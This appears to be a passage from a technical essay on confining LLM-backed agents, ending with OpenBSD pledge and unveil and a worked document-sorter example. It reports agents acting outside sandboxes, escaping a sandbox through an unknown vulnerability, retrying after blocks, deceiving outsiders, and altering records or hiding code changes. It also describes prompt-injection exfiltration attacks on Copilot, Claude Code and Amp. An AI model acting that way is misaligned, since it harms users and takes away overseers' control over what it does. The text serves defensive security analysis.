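To decide which kind of failure occurred, Lynch and colleagues examine what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and whether its behaviour changes when the situation does. The last of these depends least on the model's own account. Anthropic collected some evidence of this kind by replaying the incidents from a chosen point with one detail changed.

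| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the systems were real | Acted outside its sandbox about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
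| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted in 23%, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Never acted |
| Internal research model | Allowed it to end a broken task without penalty | Always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone |

The results for Opus 4.7 and the internal research model fit the charitable reading well. Opus 4.7 attacked because it assumed it had permission, and it stopped when someone clearly withdrew it. The research model persisted partly because it had no way to quit.

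Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Just before it committed to its plan, the added evidence raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that no operator would read the answer (27% of the time, against 13%), though Anthropic describes this difference as small. In the UK institute's tests, according to Axios, the models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. Deceiving outsiders is hard to call a mistake unless the model thought those people were part of the exercise too.

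None of this establishes a hostile aim. The evidence for one would be stronger if a model continued after finishing its task, refused a way out with no drawbacks, or hid its actions from the people who assigned the task.

A model that keeps trying after a refusal may need the same barriers as an attacker. Anthropic ran a limited test of this persistence with Claude Code's auto mode, which tells the agent why it has blocked an action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a simple variation and was blocked again. Verbal limits also became less effective after a few turns. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase such limits as instructions rather than as descriptions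 of the environment.

Newer models do better in these tests. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when their reasoning correctly described the environment as simulated, so the results can't show whether they would have stopped if the victim had been real. This weakness is difficult to remove from the tests. Records of ordinary work would be more informative, particularly a count of how often an agent stops, asks its user, or looks for another way after a genuine refusal.

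## Whether such programs form a category of their own

Most people sort programs into two groups: those they run with all their permissions and those they try to keep off the machine. An LLM-backed program written in good faith doesn't fit comfortably into either. The argument for giving it a separate category has four premises:

1. A category is useful to security if its members call for different defences from other programs.
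2. Benign programs get broad permissions because reviewed code fixes what they will do.
3. Nobody can rely on a malicious program to restrict itself.
4. An LLM-backed program has an honest author who can install limits, but no reviewed code fixes its behaviour.

If all four are true, the program should not have the broad permissions of benign software, and its author can remove them. Self-confinement would suit it well. But security researchers already have names for several kinds of software and people that do harm without malice. If one of those names fits these programs, the new category is unnecessary.

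### What a new category has to add

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) tried to settle the vocabulary of computer failures. It criticizes the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts" for threats that already had names. It classifies faults, the causes of errors in a system, from eight viewpoints, including whether the fault arose during development or use, whether a person caused it, and whether that person meant harm. The viewpoints would allow 256 combinations, of which the paper describes 31 as likely, while accepting that more may be found.

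A new cause is not enough to justify a new category. If a model deletes a folder because of a wrong guess, or a colleague deletes it because of a typing error, the same backup can restore it. The difference doesn't matter for planning backups, though it may matter for deciding what permissions to grant.

### Honest programs that an attacker takes over

Few users have read the code they run, and even careful reviewers miss bugs, so the premise about reviewed code describes an ideal. Zenla and Huang write in *The Untrusted Tenant* that people trust traditional software because its behaviour is fixed and predictable. (Zenla is chief technology officer of Edera, which sells isolation for AI-driven workloads.)

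Some bugs let an outsider decide what a program does. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a space that is too small, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can craft input that makes the processor run the attacker's own instructions. A malicious picture can therefore take over an image converter with such a bug, even if the converter's author is honest and its code has been reviewed. Self-confinement already protects programs like this one, so LLM-backed programs belong in a new category only if they differ from ordinary buggy ones.

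Christodorescu and colleagues find the two quite similar. They describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's mail and documents. An attacker sent a message containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked for a summary of the message, the assistant collected private data and encoded it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. They compare this to code injection after a buffer overflow, because in both cases malicious input lets an attacker control a benign program and use its permissions.

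The comparison is weaker for repairs. A developer can fix an overflow, and processors can mark memory as writable or executable but not both, which prevents many such attacks even when the bug remains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar point about databases. In an SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the visitor's text as an instruction. Language models have no such separation between instructions and data, and David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

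The attacker also gains something different. Someone who exploits an overflow runs code inside the process and can attempt any system call the process is allowed to make, while someone who hijacks a model can only request the tools that the harness offers. Ana's sorter offers only two, so in this respect it is safer than an image converter with an overflow. A coding agent that can run any command lacks this advantage.

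Buggy software does most of its security damage when somebody attacks it. Zenla and Huang point out that nobody attacked Replit's agent when it deleted a live database, and write that "autonomy plus access was enough". An ordinary bug can also destroy data without an attacker, but the developer can usually reproduce it and correct the line responsible, whereas an LLM-backed program may have no such line.

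The premise is therefore true in a weaker form. Reviewed code makes unexpected behaviour rare and usually fixable, though it does not guarantee how a program will behave. When a model picks the next action, however, unanticipated actions are part of normal operation.

### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm without a bug in the ordinary sense or an attacker's code. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file named `(SYSX)STAT`. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

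Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The same directory held `(SYSX)BILL`, the billing records. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds something wrong with each:

- The compiler could refuse any file in another directory, but users had good reasons to want their output there.
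- It could refuse files in SYSX, but the name "SYSX" did not exist when the programmers wrote this code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there.
- It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence for SYSX and the permissions of the user who started it. When the compiler opened a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

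Hardy's remedy is a capability, which both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for those records to give the compiler.

Hardy's story explains much about LLM-backed programs. Someone who sends Ana a letter is in the same position as the user who typed the billing file's name. A developer who gives an agent another tool can make safe code dangerous, as the Tymshare staff did. Numbering Ana's documents so that the model never names a file applies part of Hardy's remedy.

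But Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output. In each place, its programmers knew whose authority they meant to use and lacked only a way to express it. In an LLM-backed program, one model handles Ana's request and the stranger's letter together. Even if the operating system let the program declare whose authority it was using, the model would have to decide, and the letter could influence its decision. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the risk but can't remove it.

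Many developers let the model decide which requests are authorised. According to *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), agent frameworks "trust the least trustworthy component in the system" to control authority. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that even a model that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests would be a poor gatekeeper, because an attacker can search for the 1% it allows.

David C mentions a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes information from that party. Applied strictly, the rule would stop Ana's sorter from filing anything, because the electricity company has no right to create files on her computer. A looser version, in which a letter can influence only harmless actions, would leave the sorter usable.

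Capabilities also have a limit, which *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves. A monitor that checks where a program may send data, but not what or how much it sends, cannot prevent leaks to a permitted destination that an outsider can see. This explains why network limits did not stop the hijacked Claude Cowork from leaking files through Anthropic's servers. Preventing such leaks also requires examining the content.

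The confused deputy also doesn't describe the many cases of overreach in which an agent serves a single user and does more than that user asked. A deputy is confused about whom it serves, so there must be at least two parties it could be serving.

### Malicious and unwanted software

Self-confinement cannot be relied on to protect users from malicious programs, because a malicious author may not give up the permissions that matter. Once a process has irrevocably given up a permission, the kernel enforces the limit whatever the author's motives. But a free game written to steal address books could renounce every file and service on the computer except the address book and the network, and it could still steal the player's address book.

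Antivirus companies already recognize a group between benign and malicious software, which they call "potentially unwanted" programs. It includes browser toolbars that arrive bundled with another download and free utilities that show advertisements and collect browsing data. The user may have agreed to this in a notice that few people read. Like an overreaching agent, such a program does something useful but also does things its user doesn't want.

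The resemblance is mostly superficial. A toolbar's author wants it to collect the data and profits when it does, so he has little reason to confine it. The sorter's developer gains nothing when it misfiles a letter or leaks a key, although he may leave permissions broad because tight limits cause failed tasks and complaints.

Unwanted software also behaves much more consistently from copy to copy than Ana's sorter does. An antivirus company can examine one copy, decide that it is objectionable, and warn everybody else who has it. Examining one copy of the sorter would reveal little about what another copy will do with somebody else's mail. The usual response to unwanted software is to remove it, which doesn't help Ana because she wants the sorter.

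### Accidents, bad decisions and careless insiders

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues covers much of what goes wrong with agents. It separates malicious faults from nonmalicious ones and divides the nonmalicious ones into mistakes and bad decisions. Incidents from the earlier sections fit several of its classes.

| Class of fault | What it covers | An LLM-backed example |
|---|---|---|
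| Mistake | An unintended action of which the person is not aware | The clean-up command that also deleted a Reddit user's home folder |
| Bad decision | An intended action that is wrong, such as breaking a procedure without realising the possible damage | The PocketOS agent's use of a token issued for another job |
| Intrusion attempt | An outside attempt, with a malicious objective, to reach data or disrupt the system | The email that led an OpenClaw agent to reply with a private key |
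| Deliberate development fault | A developer's trade-off, for instance to make a system easier to use | A harness that keeps all of its user's permissions |

The entry for bad decisions includes an operator's attempt to overcome "an unforeseen situation", which fairly describes what the PocketOS agent did.

The taxonomy also shows how faults combine. An external attack normally succeeds only if the system already has a vulnerability, which may be a deliberate trade-off. When a hostile email causes a program to empty a mailbox, the sender's malice and the developer's decision to leave the permissions broad are both causes, but the developer can correct only the permissions.

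The classes are harder to apply when they depend on someone's state of mind. To tell a mistake from a bad decision, an investigator has to establish what the operator was aware of. With a model, the evidence is mostly text the model produced, and Anthropic has already had to withdraw claims about what its models believed in the summer of 2026.

Avižienis and colleagues allow for users and administrators that are "humans or other systems", but they mention only humans when discussing administrators' competence and objectives. They define intruders as malicious entities that try to exceed their authority. The models that entered outside systems in 2026 exceeded their authority, but apparently without malice, so they only partly fit this definition.

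The taxonomy also has a class for people who take on a job without the professional competence for it. The paper leaves it to a board of inquiry or a court to recognise such cases. A company that gives an agent access to its live database might belong in this class, but a court's ruling on the company would not make the agent's next action more predictable.

A careless employee is probably the closest human comparison. Such employees, known as negligent insiders, have legitimate access and no wish to harm their employer, but break rules for convenience. Both an employee and an agent can look for another way in when access is blocked, unlike a conventional program.

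Some tricks that work on people also work on AI agents. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack called AI ClickFix, adapted from one that criminals use on people. Instructions on a web page directed an agent to click a button, which secretly copied a malicious command to the clipboard, and then to open a terminal and paste. The agent did so and ran the command. The paper leaves open when engineers should treat a language model as a computer program and when they should treat it as a person prone to mistakes.

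Employers deal with careless staff by restricting access, requiring a second person's approval and keeping logs, and all of these methods transfer to agents. But employers also rely on training, supervision and people's desire to keep their jobs. A warning to an agent is only more text, and Anthropic's replays showed that the effect of a reminder can fade within three turns. A supervisor also can't easily keep up with an agent. Zenla and Huang argue that approval works when actions are rare and easy to understand, while agents act continuously and faster than a reviewer can read.

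The comparison also assumes that the employee has no agenda. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model acts on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Its case studies include an agent that altered records and one that hid a change to code, which a manager would not call negligence in an employee.

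### The many programs inside one model

The premise about LLM-backed programs combines two claims, that a program's author can install limits and that the code does not determine the program's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues strongly support the second claim. They write that a language model "represents all possible programs at once". The text it receives determines which of those programs it behaves like.

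One example is an agent that controls a web browser. A software developer tells it to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, saying that the work is finished. Under least privilege, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on GitLab or in the browser. If the developer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs the comment box. The right permissions have changed within a minute, and the agent has read other people's text, some of which may be hostile. An Android app is much simpler to restrict because its developer picks the permissions for a known set of tasks, and anyone can compare them with the code.

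The paper then says that agentic systems have no developer who could set access rules, only a user who may know little about security. This contradicts the other half of the premise. It describes a general browser agent reasonably well, but Ana's sorter has a developer, who chose its task and its two tools. The model could in principle behave like any program, but with only `read_file` and `copy_file`, the harness limits it to reading and copying files on Ana's computer. It could still do harm, for example by reading Ana's private keys and sending them to the model provider in the next message. A tool that runs arbitrary commands would remove the harness's limit on what the model can do.

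The premise is therefore strongest for a program with a fixed job, because an honest developer knows enough to write a policy for it. An equally honest developer of a general-purpose agent knows much less about what the program will need.

An honest author can also install a limit that doesn't last. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which a prompt injection made the agent add malicious commands to the list, and those commands then ran on the developer's machine. Self-confinement avoids this failure if the harness gives up its permissions before it acts on any of the model's output.

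Most of the standard responses to the older categories work poorly here. Developers cannot patch a model the way they patch an overflow, users don't want to remove a program they find helpful, and discipline has little effect on software. Limits on what the program can reach still work, whether the harmful action results from a stranger's message or the model's own error. Because the program's author is honest, he can write those limits himself, which nobody could expect of a malware author. These differences justify a separate category, although the recommended defence is an old one applied more widely than before.

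### How hostile to assume an agent is

Even people who build sandboxes for agents disagree about how much to distrust them. In April 2026, the developers of Sandlock, a Linux sandbox for agents, argued that agents are not adversaries and need policy more than isolation. On this view, the hard part is deciding what each step may do, and stronger isolation of the whole program adds little.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), published the next month, gives the technical case. It argues that Linux already has the building blocks for isolation and that the problem is "deciding which policies should be enforced where". An agent needs network access to install a software package, for instance, but the tests it runs afterwards should not have it. The paper also points out that many failures come from untrusted data rather than untrusted code. A step may legitimately need private data, outside communication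 and untrusted content all at once, and isolating that step can't make the combination safe.

The paper's position is more cautious than the slogan. Its threat model includes code that an attacker has influenced, but treats the kernel and the software that runs the agent as trusted and excludes kernel flaws.

Most everyday incidents support the emphasis on policy. The PocketOS agent didn't break out of anything, and a token with narrower permissions would have saved the database. But in July 2026, according to Anthropic, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox. This happened in a hacking evaluation and is weak evidence about office work, but it does show that an agent with no evident hostile aim may attack the sandbox itself. Developers can therefore no longer leave such attacks out of the threat model just because an agent is well-intentioned.

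Walters (2026), in *Agent security is just security*, thinks the field needs no new foundations, because to the operating system an agent is "just another workload". For more than a decade, containers have let people start a program with no file access and then grant it selected files. A single command-line option can give a container read-only access to one credential file. Walters is puzzled by the sudden interest in Landlock, which he considers useful mainly as a second layer, for applications that isolate themselves further inside a container or virtual machine.

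In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, an article from the software company Red Hat, Geiger (2026) agrees that the security problems are old. Coding agents run commands, change files and use the network, which Geiger calls the "same capability profile as a compromised workload". An administrator who knows how to contain a hacked server therefore already knows most of what is needed to contain an agent.

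Walters makes one exception, for credentials. An ordinary program in a container gets a few fixed credentials, and an attacker usually has to take over the program completely to steal them. The credentials an agent needs change from task to task, and a prompt injection may be enough to make it reveal those it holds. Walters expects this to require new tools. The exception is significant because credentials were central to both the PocketOS deletion and the OpenClaw leak. They are also where a model's unpredictability matters most, because a container can hide or provide a credential but cannot affect how the agent uses one it legitimately holds.

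By contrast, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that training and filters make misbehaviour less likely but guarantee nothing, and that "we must therefore treat the agent as potentially malicious" and enforce policies outside the software it runs in. Its threat model covers an adversary that controls the agent from the start and then takes over the kernel of the agent's virtual machine. A second virtual machine, which the hardware isolates from the first, checks every file and network request.

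The kernel enforces the limits that an agent's process sets for itself, so those limits offer no assurance if the kernel may be compromised. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore do not trust anything inside the agent's machine to contain the agent.

Much of the support for this position comes from the summer's events. They also raise doubts about Walters' advice from March to rely on containers and virtual machines because these are proven. Abdollahi and colleagues cite agents that have since escaped from both by exploiting misconfigurations and bugs, whereas Walters' case rests on experience with workloads that rarely try to escape. A container is still much better than no isolation, which was what Walters was complaining about.

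Assuming malice has drawbacks. Airlock needs processors with special support for isolated virtual machines, and network bandwidth fell by half or more in the prototype, although the authors expect little effect on typical agent tasks. Airlock also leaves some of the most common problems unsolved. Its guarantees exclude the misuse of permitted remote services, so a hijacked agent could still upload files to an attacker's account at an approved provider. And a user who gives an agent access to the wrong folder can still lose its contents.

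Anthropic responded to its own incidents partly with measures that engineers take against attackers. It moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to have each model try to break out of the sandbox before an evaluation begins. It also asked the testers to check that every task is solvable and to state plainly what is out of bounds, which would be pointless with malware. The need for both kinds of measure is better evidence that such programs form a separate category than any definition is.

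### Three programs compared

The older categories describe Ana's document sorter almost completely. It is a confused deputy when a letter contains instructions, and otherwise resembles an image converter with a bug that nobody can patch. Its developer knows exactly what access it needs, so he can have the process drop all other access. A hostile letter could then still make it misfile or miss a document, but could not make it read Ana's keys. The developer would make the same decision whether he regarded the model as careless, gullible or hostile.

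A coding agent that reads a hostile file is harder to confine. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code in which an attacker hid a prompt in a source code file. The prompt was meant to make the agent read the project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords and access keys, and then run `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds. Claude Code asked the user before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its makers had mistakenly let it run `ping` without asking.

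The agent put the secret into an address and ran `ping` on it. Before `ping` can contact a named computer, the system has to look up the name. That query went to a server the attacker controlled, so the lookup alone was enough to deliver the secret.

The attack fits two older descriptions: software that hostile input has taken over, and a deputy that uses its authority for the wrong party. Both suggest limiting what the agent can read and contact. But a coding agent may need the keys in `.env` to publish a finished program and the network to download packages. The agent's author can block `.env` and unknown destinations by default, but someone must then decide when a task justifies an exception. The proof in *DelegateGuard* applies to any destinations that remain open. If an attacker can observe one of them, permission rules alone won't keep a secret in.

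Suppose a capable agent that can run commands has to fetch a report from a server that is switched off. Nobody has attacked the agent, and its instructions come from its legitimate user, so neither the confused deputy nor the comparison with a hijacked program fits this case. Anthropic warns evaluators that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents "will often look for other ways" to finish. The agent might, for instance, try a colleague's password that it finds in a script.

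The nearest match would be a negligent insider or, in the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, a bad decision. Self-confinement helps only as far as the policy is complete, and a gap matters more here than with the sorter. The sorter would normally find a forgotten permission by accident or because a letter mentioned it. An agent with an unfinished task has a reason to try every open route, including a readable token or a second way onto the network. Its developer should write the policy as if the agent were an attacker, and give it an easy way to report that the task cannot be done. He should also run the agent inside a container or virtual machine that someone else has configured separately, because a developer who overlooked a route once may well overlook it again when he checks his own work.

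## Self-confinement on OpenBSD: pledge and unveil

Self-confinement on OpenBSD relies on the developer knowing in advance what a program will need. The program declares those needs to the kernel through two system calls, and the kernel enforces the declaration from then on. The pledge call, introduced in OpenBSD 5.9 (2016), limits the kinds of operation a process can perform, and unveil, added in OpenBSD 6.4 (2018), limits the files it can use.

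Both calls protect against an attacker who takes over an honest program. In *pledge with a reëxecing process*, tedu (2025) describes a typical case, a web application that talks to strangers over the network and stores data in files. Anyone who takes over the process can corrupt the application's own data but can't, for example, change tedu's password.

Most programs need more permissions at startup than later. According to RubyDoc.info's *pledge*, the documentation of a Ruby library, pledge suits programs that need many kinds of operations at first and fewer once they accept user input. In Ana's sorter, the letters and the model's output both count as user input, so the sorter should give up its permissions before it handles either.

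### Declaring operations with pledge

The current manual page, OpenBSD's *pledge(2)*, divides the system's functions into about three dozen groups. Each group has a short name, called a promise, and the program passes the names it needs as a single line of text. The `cat` command on SerenityOS, another operating system that adopted both calls, begins with `pledge("stdio rpath", ...)` because it only reads files and prints them. These are the promises that matter most for the sorter:

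| Promise | What the process may do |
|---|---|
| `stdio` | Manage its memory, and use files and connections that are already open |
| `rpath` | Open files for reading |
| `wpath` | Open files for writing |
| `cpath` | Create and remove files |
| `inet` | Make and accept internet connections |
| `dns` | Look up the network address behind a name |
| `proc` | Create a copy of itself and send signals to other processes |
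| `exec` | Load and run another program |
| `unveil` | Call unveil |

Since `stdio` covers files that are already open, a program can open what it needs and then give up the ability to open anything else. A process that pledges an empty list can only compute in memory and exit.

A program can call pledge repeatedly, but each call can only shorten its list of promises. If it asks for a promise it has already given up, the call fails. In *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD*, Bob Beck, one of unveil's two inventors, gives the network tool `nc` as an example of gradual narrowing. `nc` starts with a generous list because it can connect in many ways, then drops the promises it doesn't need for the connection the user asked for. It typically ends up with `stdio inet`.

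Larger programs can split their work between processes. OpenBSD's clock-setting service, `ntpd`, has one process that contacts time servers (`stdio inet`), one that looks up their names (`stdio dns`) and one that sets the clock (`settime`). The process that connects to the internet has no access to the file system. It needs certificates to check a server's identity, so it loads them into memory before it calls pledge.

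If a process attempts most operations outside its list, the kernel kills it with a signal that the program can't intercept. Rapenne (2023), in *How to add pledge to a program in OpenBSD*, shows this with qprint, a small tool that converts text to and from an email encoding. Rapenne first gave it `stdio rpath wpath`. During qprint's own tests the kernel killed it and logged this line:

`qprint[98802]: pledge "cpath", syscall 5`

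The log named the missing promise, because qprint sometimes has to create its output file. Once Rapenne had added `cpath`, all the tests passed.

Killing the process has an advantage for LLM-backed programs, because a dead process can't give the model an error to work around. But the sorter may stop halfway through a letter. A developer who finds that too harsh can add the `error` promise, which makes the kernel return an error and let the program continue, though this also gives the model another chance to try a workaround.

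pledge has a large gap, because `rpath` covers every file the user can read. Beck used the web browser Chrome as an example. Its processes had all made pledges, but pledge took away system calls and not access to particular files, so Chrome "could still go after my ssh keys", the private keys for logging in to other machines.

### Limiting files with unveil

unveil closes this gap. A program calls it with a path and up to four letters: `r` for reading, `w` for writing, `c` for creating and removing, and `x` for running a file as a program. As the manual page OpenBSD's *unveil* explains, the first call hides the whole file system except that path. Later calls can make other paths visible. If the path is a folder, the permissions apply to everything beneath it, unless the program has set different ones for something deeper inside.

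Later calls to unveil can add paths until the program locks the list. An attacker who took over the process before then could unveil the folder with Ana's keys and read them. To lock the list, the program calls `unveil(NULL, NULL)` or calls `pledge` without the `unveil` promise. The kernel then refuses any further changes.

A process keeps running after it tries to use a hidden file. The kernel returns the same error as for a file that doesn't exist, or "access denied" if the file is visible but the program lacks the right permission. *Unveil*, from isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that reviews OpenBSD's defences, points out that the application can then handle the error and continue. In Ana's sorter, the model might wrongly conclude that the file is missing and try other paths, but it couldn't access any outside the list.

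The manual warns that programs "misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear". If the sorter were written in Python, it might load part of a library only when it first needed it, so the developer would have to load all such parts before the first call to unveil. A call to unveil also applies only to the folder that exists at the time. If Ana deleted `Sorted` and made a new folder with the same name, the sorter would treat the new one as missing until she restarted the program.

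### The document sorter's calls

On OpenBSD, the sorter's developer could write the start of the program like this, in the language C:

```c
pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath inet dns unveil", NULL);

load_settings();
load_provider_key();
load_certificates();

unveil("/home/ana/Inbox", "r");
unveil("/home/ana/Sorted", "wc");

pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath inet dns", NULL);

sort_letters();
```

The calls take effect in this order:

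1. The opening pledge gives up everything the sorter never needs, such as starting other programs. The sorter can still open any file that Ana can.
2. The sorter reads its settings, the key for its account with the model provider, and the certificates that it needs to recognise the provider's server. All of this stays in memory.
3. The first unveil hides every file except those in `Inbox`, which the sorter can now only read.
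4. The next one makes `Sorted` available for writing and creating files. The sorter has no reason to read its finished copies, so the developer leaves out `r`.
5. The final pledge repeats the earlier list without `unveil`, which locks the paths.
6. The sorter opens its first letter, sends the text to the provider and acts on the model's reply.

The sorter also needs a system file that lists the servers for looking up names. The developer doesn't have to unveil it, because the `dns` promise lets the system's C library open it.

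*drop tmppath from got-notify-http* (Polo, 2026) proposes a similar change to a small program that sends notifications over the web. The change stops the program from reading any files on the system except those in the temporary folder and the certificate file.

The developer also has to check the result of every call and stop the program if one fails. The example omits these checks for brevity. Without them, a misspelt promise would make a pledge call fail while the sorter kept running without that restriction.

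With these limits in place, a mistake by the model or an attack on the sorter has the following results:

| Attempted action | Result |
|---|---|
| Read Ana's private keys or stored mail | Fails, as if the files didn't exist |
| Change the script her command line runs when it starts | Fails, as if the file didn't exist |
| Change or delete an original in `Inbox` | Fails with "access denied" |
| Read a document in `Sorted` | Fails with "access denied" |
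| Start another program | The kernel kills the sorter |
| Overwrite or delete documents in `Sorted` | Succeeds |
| File a letter in the wrong place | Succeeds |
| Send letters from `Inbox` to the model provider | Succeeds, because the job requires it |
| Send letters to some other server | Succeeds |

Most of the damage still possible in `Sorted` can be repaired. The model has no tool for deleting files, but it can overwrite a document by copying another one to the same name. If Ana has kept the originals in `Inbox`, she can sort them again, since the sorter can't alter them. She would need a backup to recover anything she put in `Sorted` by hand. The harness could refuse to overwrite existing files, though an attacker who had taken over the harness could skip that check.

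The last row is more serious. The `inet` promise allows the system calls for internet connections and can't restrict them to particular servers. The model can't choose a server at present, because the developer wrote the provider's address into the harness and neither tool accepts an address. That protection would disappear if the developer added a tool for fetching web pages. Instructions in a hostile letter could then cause the model to request a web address containing text from other letters. An attacker who exploited a bug in the harness could contact any server even without such a tool.

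The developer can prevent both by having the sorter connect to the provider during start-up and leaving `inet` and `dns` out of the final pledge. The sorter could keep using the open connection, since `stdio` allows that, but the kernel would kill the sorter if it tried to open another. If the provider closed the connection, the sorter would have to exit and start again. That is a minor inconvenience for a program that sorts the post once a day, but a greater one for a program that runs all the time.

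Rapenne notes that programs that can change their behaviour while running are complicated to pledge. The sorter avoids most of this difficulty because it performs the same kinds of operation for every letter, and the model only chooses which file to read and where to put the copy.

### When the process starts another program

Suppose some of Ana's post arrives as PDF files. The developer adds a tool that runs `pdftotext`, a program that extracts text from PDFs. The model supplies the file names. To run `pdftotext`, the sorter needs the promises `proc` and `exec`, and the developer has to unveil the program's file with `x` permission.

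The sorter's limits don't automatically apply to the converter it starts. According to the pledge manual, a new program normally starts "without pledge active, and hopefully makes a new pledge soon". According to the unveil manual, it starts "without any unveils". The converter can therefore open every file Ana can and contact any server. A hostile letter could lead the model to convert a tax return from another folder, or to save the converter's output over the script that her command line runs at start-up, even though the sorter can't open either file itself.

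tedu faced this problem after adding a feature that let the web application restart without losing connections. The process now needed permission to start a program. unveil limited it to starting another copy of itself, but an attacker could have chosen the new copy's options and directed its log to `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts. tedu considered the attack unlikely but fixed it anyway. The main process now starts a separate worker, and the worker gives up the ability to start programs.

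pledge's second argument solves part of the problem. It is another list of promises, which applies to any program the process starts later. `NULL`, as in the sorter's code, leaves that list unchanged, and since the sorter has never set one, a new program would start without any. The developer could instead supply a list that lets the converter use files but omits `inet`, `proc` and `exec`. The converter could then neither contact a server nor start anything else. With such a list in force, the kernel also refuses to start programs that would run with their owner's or group's rights instead of the user's.

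A program may request more promises than it inherited, because its developer didn't know about the inherited list. Its call to `pledge` then fails, and a carefully written program will stop. If the inherited list includes `error`, the kernel ignores the extra promises and the call succeeds, so the program can continue within the narrower limits.

But the second argument restricts only the kinds of operation, not the paths. According to the manual, a converter allowed to read and write files can do so anywhere Ana can. Before unveil was released, Beck wrote that promises for new programs were "not easy to use today" and needed to be combined with unveil. In 2019 OpenBSD reported that a process's unveil limits carried over to copies of itself but not to new programs it ran, and that the developers were still considering how this should work.

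There may be a way around this that the manual doesn't describe. *UNVEILRO(1)*, the manual for a separate tool, describes running other commands with a read-only view of the file system already in force. This seems to conflict with the statement that new programs start without any unveils, so a developer who wants to rely on inherited path limits should test them on the OpenBSD version in use.

A safer design for the sorter follows tedu's. A small parent process keeps the ability to start the converter, while the worker process, which handles letters and model output, gives it up. The worker sends the parent only a document number, so the model never supplies a file name. The parent opens the matching PDF and passes it to the converter already open, as the shell passes a file to `cat`. A malicious PDF could still exploit a bug in the converter, so the parent should also use pledge's second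 argument.

This design doesn't work for a coding agent, which runs commands that the model writes. The agent might need a shell, a compiler and the user's test programs, each of which may start others. Beck considered a similar case, a command that would run any program under pledge and unveil limits, such as a confined build of the system ("Pledge make build?"), and thought such things were "probably a little ways away". The current unveil manual describes the call as protection for the program that makes it, and calls hiding files from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept". A coding agent's developer can use pledge and unveil to protect the harness, but the commands need external confinement or limits that new programs inherit.

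### Use within OpenBSD and changes in 2026

Most programs that come with OpenBSD support pledge, according to Rapenne, and so do Chromium and Firefox, which users install separately. unveil spread more slowly, and 77 programs used it as of OpenBSD 6.6 (October 2019), according to isopenbsdsecu.re.

A program that calls pledge may still keep many permissions. For example, isopenbsdsecu.re lists a call by `tftpd`, a file-transfer server, that keeps `stdio rpath wpath cpath fattr dns inet`, so the server can read, change and create files and use the network. Such a server needs those abilities, but Rapenne warns that pledge achieves little in a program that asks for most of the promises.

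OpenBSD's developers are still adding pledge and unveil calls to old programs. Since the release of OpenBSD 8.0 in October 2026, the changelog lists new calls in five programs, including `ypbind`, which finds a network's directory server.

OpenBSD's main change to pledge in 2026 was to remove `tmppath`, a promise that gave programs limited access to temporary files. In the March commit message (OpenBSD, 2026), the project's founder, Theo de Raadt, wrote that `tmppath` "goes away because it sucks". De Raadt and Beck had invented unveil after struggling to extend `tmppath` to other folders. Programs can now unveil the temporary folder and pledge `rpath wpath cpath` instead.

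pledge now rejects any list that contains `tmppath`. The developers removed it from OpenBSD's own programs and fixed 18 separately packaged ones. But a privately written program that used the promise and never checked for errors would now run without the pledge it was supposed to make.

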